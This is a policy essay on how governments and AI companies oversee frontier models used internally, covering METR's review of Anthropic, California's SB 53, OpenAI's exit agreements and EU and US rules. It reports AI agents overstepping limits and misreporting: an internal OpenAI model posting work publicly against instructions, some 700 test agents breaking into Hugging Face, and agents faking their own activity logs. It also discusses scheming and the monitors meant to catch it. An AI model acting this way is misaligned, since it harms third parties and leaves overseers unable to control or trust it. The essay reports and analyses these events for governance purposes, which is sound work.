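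Much of the work these models do inside companies is programming and research, including research for the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote it. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines of code ignores their quality. By August the company was using its most capable models extensively for its own research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

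### Apollo Research's argument

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that internal use could let a leading developer increase its lead over its rivals, a dynamic it called "winner takes all". AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff. A company whose model can do part of their work will improve that model sooner, and the improved model can then do more of the work.

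Suppose two companies start level, and one has a model that doubles the speed of its research. After six months it has done a year's work at its rival's pace, so it leads by six months. If it keeps that speed, the lead grows to twelve months by the end of the year. If a better model triples its original speed in the second half of the year, the lead reaches eighteen months. The advantage compounds only in the second case, so the argument depends on each model speeding up research more than the last one did. It also depends on the rival not doing the same with its own models.

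Stix and colleagues also expected leading companies to cut back on public releases for competitive gain. A rule that applies only at release would then apply to the most capable models late or not at all. They worried most that a model might secretly pursue its own goals, which researchers call scheming, and corrupt the research it was helping with, or that a company might accumulate great power before the public or the government noticed.

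The prediction about releases has been only moderately accurate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, when it already had newer models in-house, so it was still selling its technology, but with a lag. Anthropic says it paused general releases in November for safety reasons, but the pause could still widen the gap that Stix and colleagues described if staff keep using models that customers cannot.

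Existing law may already cover some internal use of AI models. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. Whether these texts cover it depends largely on how courts and regulators read the word. California's law is more explicit and requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

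Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test a model for scheming before staff get it, set rules on who may use it and for what, and have two internal bodies supervise its use. They also wanted companies to plan with governments for emergencies, and to give selected staff and agencies a system card before internal use begins. The system card is probably the most useful of these proposals, because it would create a dated record that investigators could later compare with events.

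### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies even to agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its own staff use, if those agents substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do. A model that reaches "Critical", the level above "High", needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI's leaders make the decisions about internal use, as they do for releases.

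In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for accelerating AI research. Anthropic relies mainly on periodic risk reports, which cover models in internal use as well as released ones. It publishes a redacted version of each report and has to show the full version to only some of its staff.

The tests behind such a report can be thin. By February 2026 Claude was doing so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them. Anthropic therefore judged whether Claude could automate research mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

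These rules give the company a lot of discretion. Words such as "substantial" and "large-scale" have no agreed meaning, and outsiders usually cannot tell how long staff have had a model, how many of them use it or which tasks they may give it. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used their best models with little scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

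In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that, for the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This is sensible because a model can cause that kind of harm as soon as staff start using it.

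### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that the company was using internally. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and two months before the paper came out, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only some staff had access, and OpenAI monitored them. The model nevertheless took actions that its users had not wanted and that the company's tests had not predicted. Earlier models tended to stop when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying.

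In one case the model, which only OpenAI staff could use, posted its work on a public website although its user had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes.

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
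- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, where many existing controls check one action at a time, and that can stop the model and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. This was a limited check, because the sample was small and the model did not necessarily try the same thing twice. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

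OpenAI deserves credit for giving up the use of a valuable model for a time, apparently without outside pressure, and for later publishing embarrassing details. But it told the public only after it had restored access, and it did not say when the incidents happened, how long the pause lasted, who ordered it or whether any written rule required it. The decision may have rested on the Preparedness Framework, an unpublished guideline or the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time.

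### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that its agents had probably attacked another company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

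OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 37 days after discovering the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own findings the same day. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In a post on 20 July, OpenAI had said that it had seen no serious evasion. That may have been accurate, because the statement concerned staff use of one model, and these agents were in a test. But a reader of the post would have overestimated OpenAI's internal controls.

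A rule that covered only public release and staff's ordinary work would not have covered the attack, which happened during a test of unreleased agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Reuters reported that it had also paused internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet the stricter controls.

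OpenAI made these changes partly because of the attack. It also had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which gave it a reason under its published framework to act before release. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI would have moved as fast without the attack.

### METR's review of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it was, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expected. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November.

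METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier rate and got 1.9, but other ways of calculating the speedup gave quite different answers.

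| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |
| Benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

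METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. These internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

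The staff's figure comes from informal Slack polls, and Infobae notes that METR regarded it as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure for individuals would not apply to the whole company. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between people's work and waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the people twelve times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

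METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though this figure is very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would have added an amount equal to roughly 80% of the old rate, and other causes 20%. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

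The index favours "well-specified" tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and this is an important limit. Progress may be slower on what Chan and Huamani call "messy" tasks in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which surely include deciding which research idea deserves a month of computing time. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent one look more impressive.

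The estimate of 1.4 with other developers' models is the hardest result to reconcile with the headline figure. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. However, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if Anthropic is about to automate more of its research.

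METR's findings support the first step in Apollo Research's argument, that a company can speed up its research by using its own models. They are weaker evidence that these gains compound. METR found no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review. It also studied only Anthropic, so it could not establish that the company was pulling ahead of its rivals.

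### Just below a factor of two

The difference between a 1.9-fold and a twofold speedup in AI progress matters mainly because Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model depend partly on whether progress has doubled in speed.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

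The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. Fear of helping rivals is a poor reason for leaving that out, since a competitor could do very little by knowing that the estimate was 1.9 rather than 1.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

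Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said the company would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up to the policy. Outsiders can dispute that analysis, but Anthropic decides whether its rule applies.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

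McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that revealing what drove the acceleration was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap". This is a good reason to withhold details of training methods, which rivals could copy, but readers would need some of the same details to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic therefore named competition as a reason for withholding the evidence.

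McCandlish also said the review was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

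Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, with different publication rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

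These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR's proposals included private interviews with staff and timely publication. The interviews would be especially valuable for learning about internal use, because an employee may know that colleagues ignore a rule even if every document suggests they follow it.

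METR is fairly independent financially because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison is fair for what the evaluators can see, but not for how they are selected, since Anthropic chose METR and a bank cannot choose its examiner.

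## California's law and the protection of employees who report

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give the government some information. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. The act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it protects some employees who report that a company has not done so.

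### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would also have required yearly audits by outsiders and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

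Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their advice in June 2025. Wiener was already working on SB 53, which in July 2025 was still about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster (Bennett, 2025, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*). The Assembly then added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

SB 53 dropped the audits and the kill switch that SB 1047 would have required. SB 1047 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, whereas SB 53 does not forbid any release. SB 53 still requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but it gives them 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. An Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

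Companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic supported it early, though it would have preferred a federal rule, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused the company of trying to dilute the duty to publish frameworks and reports. Calvin also said OpenAI had used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics (Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dismissed the allegations and questioned who funded Encode. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors, but OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

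OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Goryachev, a technology blogger, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Several of the main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help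 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review at least yearly |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the release |
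| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use. It must send the summaries on internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from California's public records law. The state may therefore learn about a risky internal model without the public finding out.

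A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, which gives investigators time to request it.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The publicity and the investigation would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

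### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 makes each company answerable for rules it writes itself. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or a minimum period of testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

One objection is that this rewards vague promises. In the earlier example of one week's outside testing, a company that had promised four weeks would now have broken the law and might owe up to $1 million, while one that had promised "a suitable period" would probably have complied. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to make their promises less specific.

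The company can also change its framework first. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its justification, so it could apparently weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. It would need to be careful about what it said in the meantime, because the report required at release must summarise how it followed the framework, and the law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance. The duty to justify changes also leaves room for unannounced revisions.

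A company that broke a promise used to face only criticism, but under California's law the state can now investigate and punish the violation. The law also requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from test results, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. A company that keeps its framework vague while boasting about its precautions elsewhere may break the law's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

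California's law discourages companies from deleting promises they have already made, because they must publish the weaker text and give a reason. It does much less to make them promise anything new. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

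### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over the wording of one company's safety framework arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

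The two sides read the framework's sentence about these safeguards differently.

- The Midas Project thinks that a High rating for cybersecurity is enough to require them.
- OpenAI thinks that they are necessary only when a High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Calvin wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have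 clarified an unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to act against its developer. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained the rule when it needed the narrower reading, then used tests it knew to be imperfect to show that it had complied. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, which gives OpenAI a motive to hurry but doesn't prove that a rival affected the decision.

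A court might not accept honest confusion as a defence. The statute excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to comply with a framework. If a judge agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincerity might reduce the penalty but not excuse the violation.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. He has instead pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

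### Why the Hugging Face attack went unreported under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the attack did not cause. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

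Snow's answer is debatable for the fourth kind. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. METR published this 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about it. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how large an increase is material.

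Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". His complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

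OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Both rely on older law, and he probably chose them because they cover harm well short of a catastrophe. He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, so if each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. The same number of violations under SB 53 could cost $80 million. But courts can count violations generously, as the New Mexico jury did with Meta, and Bonta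 also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

California can punish a broken rule under SB 53 only if the government learns of it. Employees are often the only people who could report it, and until May 2024 OpenAI made it very expensive for former employees to speak.

Vox reported that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

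Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later, Vox published further details from company documents. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers that gave the company broad power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Kwon and another executive had signed a termination letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Staff who asked for more time to consult a lawyer met resistance.

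Altman's signature shows that he formally approved papers containing the power to take equity, and that more than one senior person had put their name to the policy. It doesn't prove that he had read the terms, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

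The secrecy clause made the agreements especially effective because outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaint or could not afford to make one. OpenAI dropped the terms less than a week after the first article, although people inside the company had known about them for much longer. The public also learned about GPT-4o's one week of tests and Meta's chatbot standards through disclosures that the companies had not authorised.

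### What the employee protections change

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting, or from making or enforcing a contract that prevents the report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the act. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised companies that they might have to revise their employment agreements and internal reporting channels.

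An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way even without the report. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and the company may have to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These requirements address a problem that ethics staff described to Ali and colleagues. The staff had nobody with authority to turn to when a product team ignored them.

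The act protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a product manager who overhears that the tests were a sham may not. An older California law still protects other workers who report violations to the government. The act also does not mention former employees, who were bound by OpenAI's exit agreements.

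Protection also depends on what the employee reports. This part of the law would not protect a Meta employee who objected to romantic chats with children, because the danger is not catastrophic as the statute defines it. An OpenAI employee who thought one week was too short to test GPT-4o would have had to argue that the company had broken its framework or created a catastrophic danger.

The act protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list journalists. The reports are exempt from the public records law, and the attorney general's yearly summary, due from January 2027, must be anonymous and leave out trade secrets. The act may therefore help the state find out what a company has done, but the public will still depend on leaks unless the state sues.

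### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which Wiener had dropped from his own proposal.

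Audits matter because regulators and others who read a company's framework cannot easily tell whether the company followed it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. However, Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events, even though it had detected irregular activity weeks before that period. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate could refuse such conditions, provided the law gave it the right to see the evidence.

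In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations".

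Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so a company with something to hide can decline. An audit may reduce a company's legal liability, though, and customers or insurers may come to expect one.

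Newsom seemed to accept that this was not enough. Nine days after signing the bills, he ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that required one. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could block any such requirement.

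## Why governments act later than companies: the European Union and Washington

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. California's law took effect 37 months later, and the European Union could not fine the developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT until seven months after that. By December 2026 Congress had still passed no comprehensive law on AI. Yet both the EU and Washington had started early. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, had drafted its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's launch, and President Biden signed a long executive order on AI 11 months after it.

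### The European timetable

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly regulated AI by its use. It classed software for hiring or medical devices as high-risk and would have required its makers to manage risks and allow human oversight, among other duties. ChatGPT did not fit these categories, because the same model could write a poem, sort job applications or explain a medical scan. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models.

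| Date | Step | Full months after ChatGPT | A model release near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 19 before | GPT-3, ten months earlier |
| 13 June 2024 | EU adopts the Act | 18 | GPT-4o, one month earlier |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions apply, for example on social scoring | 26 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven weeks later |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose models | 31 | Grok 4, one day earlier |
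| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 32 | GPT-5, the same month |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine their developers | 44 | Claude Fable 5, under two months earlier |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring | 60 | |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to products such as medical devices | 68 | |

The voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter covers many of the same subjects as California's law, including safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. The code was published more than two months after the Act's deadline, which left developers 23 days to read it before the duties applied.

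When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, those duties were four months from taking effect, and the Commission could not fine Google until sixteen months after the release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Within 24 days of gaining these powers, it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

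The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a year later for products such as toys and lifts. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties by 16 months for the uses and 12 months for the products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards for companies and the national bodies that would check compliance. The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models. The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

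### Washington's reversals

Biden's order mainly assigned tasks to federal agencies, and nine months later the White House (2024) announced that they had completed on schedule every task due by then. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

| Date | Federal action | Full months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order | 11 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | 25 |
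| 1 July 2025 | Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | 31 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | 36 |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary system for reviewing models before release | 42 |
| 12 June 2026 | Government restricts two Anthropic models through export controls | 42 |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 45 |

For much of this time the administration tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the ten-year ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In February 2026 the White House called a Utah Republican's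 bill, which resembled California's law, "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that federal rules can override a law such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the agency has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

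Congress could override state laws, but it has not agreed on how. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

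The administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered requiring a government review before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary one. Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later without publishing it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

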